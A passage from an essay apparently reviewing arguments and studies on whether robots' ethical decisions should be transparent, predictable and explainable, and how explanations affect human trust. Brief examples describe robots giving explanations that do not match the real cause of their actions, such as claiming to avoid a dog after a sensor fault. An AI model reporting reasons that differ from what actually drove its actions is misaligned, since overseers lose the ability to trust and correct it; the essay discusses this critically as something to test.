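A robot can also be partly random and still predictable where it counts. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot that answers calls from three patients and has to recharge its battery. In the simplest version, it decides in three steps:

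1. It removes the options that its moral principles forbid. If a call is urgent, it must answer. If the call is minor and the battery is too low to answer it and get back to the charger, it must recharge. Otherwise it may do either.
2. It keeps whichever remaining options best serve its goals.
3. If more than one is left, it picks at random.

Although nobody can predict which of two equally good options this robot will choose, everybody can predict what matters to a patient, which is that it won't drive off to the charger while the patient's heart has stopped.

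This version works only if the robot has information about how urgent each call is. In the more realistic version, it has only the probability of each kind of call. It scores each option for the strength of the moral reasons behind it and for its usefulness, then adds the two scores. In one example from Baum and colleagues, an option that scores 18 for moral reasons and 3 for usefulness beats one that scores 10 and 10, by 21 to 20. If the second option's usefulness rose to 12, it would win by 22 to 21, despite its weaker moral reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody could then guarantee that the robot would always try to save a life.

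This objection does not defeat the argument if the word "deterministic" is removed from it. A robot needs firm limits on what it will do when someone could get hurt, but its behaviour within those limits can be unpredictable. Most passengers can't predict which lane a taxi driver will choose, but they are confident that she won't drive on the pavement.

### Real causes and good reasons

An explanation can be clear and convincing but false. For example, one robot model could name one arm in its written plan and then move a different one. Baum and colleagues try to avoid this by having their robot store the arguments it weighed and use that record as its explanation. However, they concede in a footnote that if part of the robot is a black box, someone may have to reconstruct its arguments afterwards, and the reconstruction may not reflect the true reasons.

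Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, don't think opacity matters much. They point to psychologists who hold that people also act on intuition first and find reasons later. Society mostly tolerates this if the action and the reasons meet its moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld propose treating an opaque AI system as the robot's intuition and adding a separate "governor" that searches for a justification under written moral and legal rules. They even consider using a second neural network to produce the reasons, although that network would also be opaque.

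Whether a justification is enough depends on what people need it for. A governor that checks each action before the robot performs it can do a lot of good without knowing what actually caused the robot to select it. If a delivery robot were about to park across a wheelchair ramp, the governor could stop it because there would be no acceptable justification for parking there.

A justification is much less useful after an accident, because it may not identify the cause. Suppose a loose sensor makes a delivery robot swerve into a flower bed, but the robot reports that it was avoiding a dog. There was a dog, and avoiding it would have been a good reason to swerve, but the robot may swerve again because of the sensor and hit a pram. Engineers can catch this kind of error by replaying the recorded data with the dog removed. If the software still commands a swerve, the explanation was wrong. Testing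 explanations is the best answer to the worry that they may be false, and it requires a recorder.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld's comparison with people also raises the question of whether it is fair to hold robots to a higher standard than nurses, if patients trust nurses without being able to inspect their reasoning.

One reason to require more transparency from a robot than from a nurse is that patients have other grounds for trusting the nurse. She could lose her licence, her colleagues can question her, and she knows from her own life what pain is like. None of this applies to a robot. Unlike a nurse, a robot can also be fitted with a recorder, so holding it to her standard would mean giving up evidence that is fairly cheap to collect.

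But the comparison shows that people can have good grounds for trust without seeing how a decision was made. In a talk that *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) summarises, Andrea Aler Tubella proposes providing such grounds for machines by putting a "glass box" around an opaque system. Engineers translate a moral value into rules about what may go into the system and what may come out, and then monitor both. For a delivery robot, respect for wheelchair users might become a rule that it never stops within a metre of a ramp. Anyone could check whether the robot follows that rule without understanding how it picks its parking spots. The method covers only values that someone can turn into such rules, so it would help less with a patient who is afraid of injections.

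### When people don't like what they see

Alaieri writes that "trust is a clear result of enabling transparency and explanations", but that depends on what people find. Suppose a hospital publishes the log of a robot like the one Baum and colleagues imagine, and families read that it ignored a patient's call because it put the chance of an emergency at 2%. The patient was in fact having an emergency and died. Trust in the robot would fall, and probably should, at least until the hospital changed how the robot weighs such calls.

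The possibility that transparency will lower trust in a robot is a serious problem for anyone who recommends transparency as a way to win customers. It does not undermine the view that people need grounds for deciding whether to trust a robot, because what they learn may give them good reason not to.

Explanations may also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. Farooq and Iqbal warn that simplified explanations can give people misplaced confidence, and Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. Alaieri similarly worries that drivers will rely too heavily on cars that are only partly automated. His disclosure stage could help if labels listed what a robot can't do. None of the label's five parts is meant for this, although a maker could include some of it under the robot's autonomy level.

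### People who take advantage

If pedestrians know that a driverless car will always stop for them, they can step out in front of it whenever they like. Other drivers can cut in, knowing it will brake. Alaieri touches on this "bullying" of driverless cars and suggests that laws may be needed against it. Baum and colleagues designed their hospital robot so that patients don't tell it how urgent their calls are, because patients might learn to call everything urgent. The serious drawback is that the robot has to guess which calls are emergencies.

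It would be a terrible idea to make robots unpredictable in the decisions that matter most, though critics of transparency could conclude that we should. If cars were designed to occasionally not stop, to discourage people from stepping out, death would become a possible penalty for jaywalking. It is much better to have cars that always stop and accept slower traffic, or to fine people who abuse the cars' caution, using video from the cars as evidence. Some would say that streets people can cross safely are not a problem.

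Secrecy makes more sense for minor decisions. A maker could publish the rule that its car never forces its way into a gap, but not the exact distance at which it gives way to a pushy driver. The car could also vary that distance a little, as long as every distance was safe. Secrecy also makes sense for security details. A delivery company can tell the public what its robots record without publishing how to unlock the lid.

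### The red light and the ambulance

A driverless car that never crosses a red light would block an ambulance even when the junction is clear and moving forward a few metres would let the ambulance pass. The patient may die even though the car's maker has disclosed the rule, everyone could have predicted the result, and the explanation fits in one sentence.

Alaieri uses a similar case to show how hard it is to program exceptions to a rule. The case also shows that a decision can be transparent, predictable and explainable but still wrong.

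Each exception added to a strict rule brings back some of the perception errors and opportunities for abuse that the rule avoided. For example, a car that must stop at red lights could be allowed to move past one if an emergency vehicle is directly behind it with its siren on, the emergency vehicle has no other way past, and nothing is coming. The car would still be predictable, but it would have to recognise a siren and judge whether the junction was clear, and a prankster with a loudspeaker could send it through a red light.

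The strict rule may be right in some situations. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while still obeying traffic signs. A car that edges over the line can be hit from the side, and an ambulance driver who knows that no car will cross can plan her way around them. This is the best argument for Alaieri's recommendation that driverless cars follow deontological rules at first, because people can predict them more easily than utilitarian calculations. Strict rules work well at traffic lights, where a car has only two or three options, but they would fail more often for a care robot, which faces far more varied situations.

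Transparency does help people notice a bad rule before the car is on the road. Anyone who reads "never crosses a red light" can foresee that the car will block an ambulance, and can complain to the maker or the regulator. If the car had learned to stay put at red lights from thousands of hours of driving data, people might not discover the problem until an ambulance was stuck behind it.

### Deserving trust and winning it

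Most of the trouble with the argument comes from conflating two claims. The first is that people have good reason to rely on a robot's ethical decisions only if the robot is transparent, predictable and explainable. The second is that people will actually rely on those decisions only if the robot has those qualities. Alaieri and Vellino move from the first to the second within a few lines. They write that a person without an explanation has no "grounds" for trust, which is about justification, and then that an explanation could be the foundation for "inducing" trust, which is about psychology.

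The thesis does the same on a larger scale. Alaieri asks when trust in a robot's ethical decisions is justified, answers that it takes disclosure, transparency and explanation, and looks for support in comments people had posted online. Such comments can show what people say they want from a robot, but not that a robot with those features deserves to be trusted. Kerstin Eder, in the seminar report by Fisher and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is subjective and comes and goes, from trustworthiness, which engineers should be able to demonstrate.

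If the argument is about when trust is justified, it needs two changes. It should require predictability only where someone could be harmed or wronged, and it shouldn't require every user to understand the robot. Air passengers have good reason to trust an aircraft whose controls they don't understand, because independent inspectors and accident investigators can understand them. Alaieri leaves open whether people need detailed explanations themselves or only need to know that explanations exist if a court asks for them. Trust will often be justified if the explanations exist and someone competent who doesn't work for the maker can demand and test them.

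With these changes, the argument does not rule out learning robots. Their makers would have to show by testing that the robots stay within their limits, and test them again whenever they had learned something new. Alaieri and Vellino are right that such robots are harder to trust, in the sense that testing them takes more work than reading a list of rules.

None of this settles whether people will trust such robots, and calling a robot ethical might make them trust it less when it fails. Kai Spiekermann, another speaker at the seminar, distinguishes trusting something to be reliable from trusting someone to be committed to you. People feel disappointed when a reliable thing fails, but betrayed when a committed person fails them. If a care robot blocks a woman's way to the bathroom, she may be merely annoyed if its label promised "stops for obstacles", but might never let it near her again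 if the label said "respects your dignity".

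## What studies show about trust and acceptance

Alaieri and Vellino claim that people will rely on a robot's decisions if the robot is transparent, predictable and explainable, and researchers can test this. Most of the relevant experiments concern ordinary decisions, such as which way to go or when to take a pill. Other studies are about how people react when a machine makes a moral decision.

### How closely explanation and trust go together

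Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of an AI system and people's trust in it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 0.194.) Assuming that both follow a bell curve, someone who finds a system more explainable than most people do has about a 56% chance of also trusting it more than most people do, compared with 50% if explainability and trust were unrelated.

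Atf and Lewis call this relationship "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. It also varies so much that, from the spread they report, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Some of this variation may come from researchers defining trust differently. Haring (2023) complains in *On Robot Acceptance and Trust* that robotics has no shared definition of trust, and that researchers often redefine it to suit their own experiments, so their results are hard to compare.

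Explanations may work well even if they correlate only weakly with trust, because a good explanation of a bad decision should lower trust. Suppose half the systems in a study were good and half were bad, and the explanations worked perfectly. Trust would rise in the good systems and fall in the bad ones, and the average effect might be close to zero. The correlation therefore can't show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it. It also can't establish that explanations affect trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations more convincing.

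Atf and Lewis looked at AI in general. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, covers robots and sorts the influences on trust into those that come from the person, the robot and the situation. Kalluri (2026) used its results to check a computer model in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, and reports that trust had a correlation of 0.60 with a robot's performance, which includes its reliability, and 0.45 with its other attributes, which include transparency.

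These second-hand figures need caution. Kalluri describes the meta-analysis as covering 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The 0.45 figure is also for a category that includes predictability and humanlike features, so it doesn't measure transparency alone.

The finding that performance matters most is easier to believe than the exact numbers. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, found an average correlation of only 0.26 across all the factors they examined, but performance had the greatest influence. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the 2021 analysis confirmed that robot-related factors matter more than person-related ones.

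A robot's performance seems to influence people's trust in it more than anything else about the robot. But a good record on routine jobs is poor evidence of how it will handle rare moral decisions, so people may trust its ethics for bad reasons.

People may also care more about who made a system than about how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but these hardly changed their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mostly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. If people think about robots the same way, even an informative label may do little to increase trust if the manufacturer wrote it.

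### When a robot does something unexpected

Alaieri and Vellino imagined an onlooker who loses trust in a robot because its correct decision looks wrong to her. An experiment described in *Trust in the Danger Zone* provides some evidence that people react this way. Participants rated their trust in a robot that assessed how threatening a situation was. Their trust averaged about 4 on a five-point scale when the robot's verdict matched the danger they could see, and about 2.5 when it didn't. This is a sensible way to judge a robot, since a verdict that contradicts the visible evidence is often wrong, but it would also lower trust in a robot whose sensors had detected something people couldn't see.

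Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested whether an explanation helps when a robot does something unexpected. Each of the 82 participants played a soldier in a virtual mission, who had to reach a drop zone with a four-legged robot before a helicopter arrived with supplies. In a training mission, the robot led the way over a bridge, as planned. In the real mission, it left the planned route.

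The robot said nothing to half the participants, but gave the other half regular updates and explained that it had turned because the river had dried up, opening a faster route. The researchers also varied the result. Some participants crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, while others found quicksand and missed the helicopter.

The robot that explained itself scored an average of 5.1 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the silent one. The gap was 1.2 points just after the turn and had shrunk to 0.8 by the end. The mission's result mattered more than the explanation. Once participants knew the result, those who had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those who had failed. The explanation didn't noticeably reduce the effect of failure.

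During training, one group heard regular updates such as "approaching bridge" and the other heard nothing, but the two groups trusted the robot about equally. Their trust differed only when the robot had something surprising to explain, so the regular updates probably weren't what raised trust.

For the participants who met quicksand, however, the robot's explanation that the river was dry was misleading. They had no way of knowing this until they reached the river, and up to then they trusted the robot about as much as the participants for whom the explanation was true. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible explanation raises trust, whether or not it is correct.

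The questionnaire also rated three parts of trustworthiness separately: ability, integrity and benevolence, which here meant acting in the participant's interest. Explaining the turn raised the ratings for ability and integrity but had no significant effect on benevolence. Patients need to know whether a care robot is acting for their good, and this experiment gives no sign that explanations would persuade them. However, choosing a route gives a robot little opportunity to show benevolence. The participants were also mostly young Dutch adults sitting at a computer, with nothing at stake.

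### Explanations that didn't raise trust

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit. They showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot telling its user to take her medicine at 4 p.m., although she remembered it as 5 p.m. One version only repeated the time. A more transparent version explained that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad, using the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.

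Viewers then rated how reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent the robot seemed. Neither the explanation nor the friendlier manner made a significant difference to any of the five ratings. But the explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong:

| Most likely reason for the mismatch | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
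| Something was wrong with the robot or its settings | 20% | 19% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% |

Viewers took in the explanation, but they didn't rate the robot that gave it as significantly more transparent. They may have thought any robot should be able to say where its information came from. It may also be hard to judge a robot's character from one short video.

The user benefits more from knowing that someone may have changed her medicine schedule than from thinking more highly of the robot. The change could be a mistake by her partner, a child playing with the iPad, or an attempt to harm her. An explanation that leads her to check has served its purpose even if her trust in the robot stays the same.

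People may want a say in what a robot does as well as information about it. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people four videos of a robot helping a human coach. The robot had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. In some videos, it asked her permission before sharing what it had found. In some, it told her in detail what it had worked out, including that a calendar entry for "date night" might mean intimate activity.

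Viewers gave higher ratings for trust and respect for privacy when the client could stop the robot from sharing something. Telling her more about the robot's inferences had no significant effect on the privacy ratings, which isn't surprising, because few people would be reassured to learn that a robot had made inferences about their love life. The study tested only four of the eight possible combinations of features, so it can't show whether transparency helps more when people also have control.

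Alaieri's model has little to say about control, beyond a label that tells buyers which settings they can edit.

### Acceptance and moral trust

*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports clearer benefits from an experiment that separately varied how explainable, predictable and legible a robot's behaviour was. Legibility is how easily people can tell what a robot is trying to do as it acts. All three significantly affected people's acceptance of the robot and their trust in its performance. None needed the others to have an effect, so a designer who can provide only one may still increase acceptance and trust.

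The results differed for moral trust, which is trust that a robot is honest and well-meaning rather than merely competent. Explainability and legibility affected moral trust, but predictability had no significant effect. Alaieri and Vellino expected predictability to help people trust a robot's ethics. This result counts against them, though it doesn't prove that predictability had no effect. They might be wrong because a robot can behave badly in a predictable way.

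Transparency may also increase acceptance at work. *robot transparency and employees acceptance* (2025) describes research in which employees were more willing to accept a transparent robot because they judged that they could rely on it, not because they felt emotionally attached to it. Reliance is the better basis for acceptance, since being attached to a robot does not make an employee safer around it.

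### Trusting a robot too much

People sometimes rely on a robot they have just seen perform unreliably, so makers may not need to show that their robots deserve trust before people will use them.

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. Then the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants hadn't used before, although they could have gone back the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

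This experiment is more convincing than a questionnaire because it measured what people did in a situation that seemed dangerous. But it had only 26 participants, and people in a university experiment may assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Some may also have thought that an emergency robot would know the building better than they did.

Wang and colleagues also describe overtrust in their study of the medicine robot. Of the 166 viewers who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. Even among the 35 who thought the mismatch most likely came from the robot, 16 said they would follow its advice, as did 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the information.

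The results are weaker evidence of overtrust than they appear. Viewers were asked to imagine being the user, but they had no memory of the right time, only a video of a woman who said she remembered it. People do forget when to take their medicine, so believing the robot could be reasonable. The robot-related reasons also included an updated setting, which might have been correct. The most worrying answers came from people who suspected a malfunction or interference but would still have taken the medicine early.

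An explanation might have made people slightly more careful. Of those who chose between the two times, 63% followed the robot that gave an explanation and 73% followed the one that didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the difference, the explanation would have been useful because it made people rely on the robot less.

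### What people wrote about moral cars

None of these experiments asked people to judge a robot's moral decision. Alaieri looked for opinions on such decisions in two groups of online comments. One group came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose who should die when a driverless car's brakes fail. The other came from an *MIT Technology Review* article called "Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill".

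Alaieri collected 785 comments and kept 287, leaving out jokes and replies to other people. He then sorted the opinions in them into categories. A comment could contain several opinions. He reports 496 opinions, but his tables list 225 from the Moral Machine and 241 from the article, a total of 466.

These were the most common specific opinions about the Moral Machine:

| Opinion | Number out of 225 |
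|---|---|
| The car should minimise deaths, whoever the people are | 36 |
| Machines shouldn't decide who dies | 30 |
| The car should keep straight | 21 |
| The scenario is unrealistic | 19 |
| The passengers should die because they chose to ride | 16 |
| The pedestrians should die because they broke the law | 16 |
| The commenter wouldn't trust or buy such a car | 15 |

Only 43 of the 225 opinions favoured sacrificing the passengers or the pedestrians. Most either rejected the choice or proposed a way out of it, such as scraping along a wall, shutting down the engine or, in one comment, using a parachute.

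Ten comments contained both of the two most common opinions, even though these look like opposites. The commenters wanted as few deaths as possible and didn't want a machine to choose the victims. These wishes are consistent if the car follows the traffic laws and brakes as hard as it can, because it may then reduce deaths without comparing one person with another.

Alaieri concludes that one-fifth of participants rejected these cars, but he counted opinions rather than people. Of the 225 opinions, 45 were either that machines shouldn't decide or that the commenter wouldn't trust such a car. Seven comments expressed both views, so about 38 of the 127 comments, or 30%, rejected the cars, which is a larger share than he reports.

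His evidence for transparency is much weaker. He analysed the comments partly to support his model of disclosure, transparency and explanation, but he acknowledges that none of his categories concerned explanation. He counted the opinion that a car should keep straight as support for transparency, because going straight would be predictable. One commenter did say that a car "should always move in a predictable direction", but others preferred going straight because swerving might kill more people, which is a view about safety rather than transparency.

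Several of his other classifications are harder to defend. He counts extra safety features and roads without pedestrians as support for transparency, although a manufacturer can add an external airbag without disclosing how the car makes decisions. He even counts the view that machines shouldn't decide who dies as support for disclosure, but people who object to a machine making that decision haven't asked for a label describing how it will do so.

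The comments are still useful as a list of worries that a questionnaire might have missed. Readers of the article feared that criminals would force a car to swerve by jumping in front of it or putting mannequins in the road. Some thought it unfair for passengers to die because of a jaywalker, and one asked whether the driver would have to die for five deer. But people who comment on such articles aren't typical of the public, and Alaieri had no information about who they were, so the counts can't show how common any of these views is.

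### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from the Moral Machine website in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The sample was huge, but the players had chosen to visit the site, and they had to pick one group or the other.

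That restriction affected the results. In a 2020 reply, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did so when the sides differed in traits such as gender or social status. Someone forced to choose between a doctor and a homeless man may choose the doctor without believing that cars should check people's jobs. Alaieri's commenters had a text box instead of two buttons, and most used it to reject the choice in some way.

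People's answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves inside the car. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked 182 people about a car that could save ten pedestrians by killing its one passenger. About 76% thought sacrificing the passenger would be more moral. Yet in further surveys, people were happier for others to buy such cars than to buy one themselves.

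People were even less keen to buy a driverless car if the law required it to minimise deaths. Another 393 participants rated how likely they were to buy one on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 21 with this requirement, and 59 if the government didn't regulate whom the car should save. Bonnefon and colleagues pointed out that such a law could lead to more deaths overall, because people who refused to buy a safer driverless car would go on driving themselves.

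This is the most direct evidence that disclosing a robot's moral principles can reduce acceptance, even among people who agree with the principles. An honest, clear label such as "will sacrifice you to save ten strangers" would badly hurt sales, so makers would have a strong reason not to disclose the principles. If buyers have a right to this information, a law would probably have to enforce it.

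The surveys may exaggerate how much this would matter in practice, because answers about an imaginary purchase are at best a rough guide to what people will buy. The participants had just read about a car killing its passenger, while a real buyer also thinks about the price, the commute and the far more common ordinary crashes that the car might avoid.

### Who should make the decision

Some people object to a machine making a moral decision, regardless of what it decides. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), covering driving, medicine, law and the military. Participants preferred a human to decide, even when they learned that the machine's decision had turned out well. This seemed to be mainly because they didn't believe a machine could fully think or feel.

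If people distrust robots' decisions because robots lack feeling, more transparency may not help much. A hospital could publish every rule its robot follows, and a patient could understand them all and still object that the robot doesn't know what it is like to be ill. Explanations might strengthen her objection by making the robot's lack of feeling more obvious.

Participants objected less when the machine only advised a person, who then decided. Later research on advice fits this result. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from *The New York Times*'s ethics column. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But advice is easier to accept than a decision because the person receiving it can ignore it, so someone who would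 ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague may not want a care robot to decide whether to lock her door.

People also judge robots by different standards once a decision has been made. Bertram Malle and colleagues studied this in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), using a story in which a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to another track, where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more for doing nothing.

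In follow-up studies published in 2016, Malle and colleagues added pictures of the robot and found that its appearance also affected blame. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing the one miner, while for a human it was the other way round. This difference between robots and people did not appear when the robot looked humanlike.

These results are a problem for Alaieri's advice that a driverless car in an unavoidable crash should keep to its lane and brake. A car looks much more like a machine than a person. If people judge it as they judged the mechanical robot, they may blame it for staying in its lane when swerving would have saved three more lives, even if they had wanted a predictable rule and its maker had announced this one years before.

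These blame judgments don't show that the car should swerve. They are a poor guide to designing a car because people judging the story know exactly who will die, while a real car can only estimate the risks. People may also blame a robot and still be willing to use it. Malle's participants judged one decision and didn't say whether they would want the robot in their mine.

### What people do

In his thesis, Alaieri cited a 2016 survey in which 75% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Ten years later, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua's November 2026 *Fortune* article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

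The two figures are compatible. Half a million rides would involve at most about one American in 700, and many riders probably travel several times a week. Most people who were afraid in 2016 have never had to decide whether to take such a ride.

Still, Waymo's ridership is strong evidence that many people will rely on a robot without knowing its moral principles. A screen in the car shows passengers their route and the vehicles and pedestrians around them, which is close to what Alaieri wanted from a running robot. Waymo also publishes crash statistics. But riders don't appear to get anything like the label he proposed, with a statement of whose safety comes first when the car can't protect everyone.

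Riders may therefore trust the car's driving and not its ethics, which ordinary trips rarely test. They also have other reasons to ride, such as price, novelty, or not having to talk to a driver. Waymo could find out whether moral principles matter to them by showing a statement of principles to a random half of its new customers and comparing how often the two groups book again.

Even that experiment would cover only customers, so it would miss people such as a cyclist whom a car passes too closely. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. One attack is weak evidence of public opinion, but Waymo's bookings could have reached a record that week despite such hostility. Acceptance by bystanders needs its own measurements, such as complaints, surveys of people who live along the routes, and how much room pedestrians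 give the cars when crossing the road.
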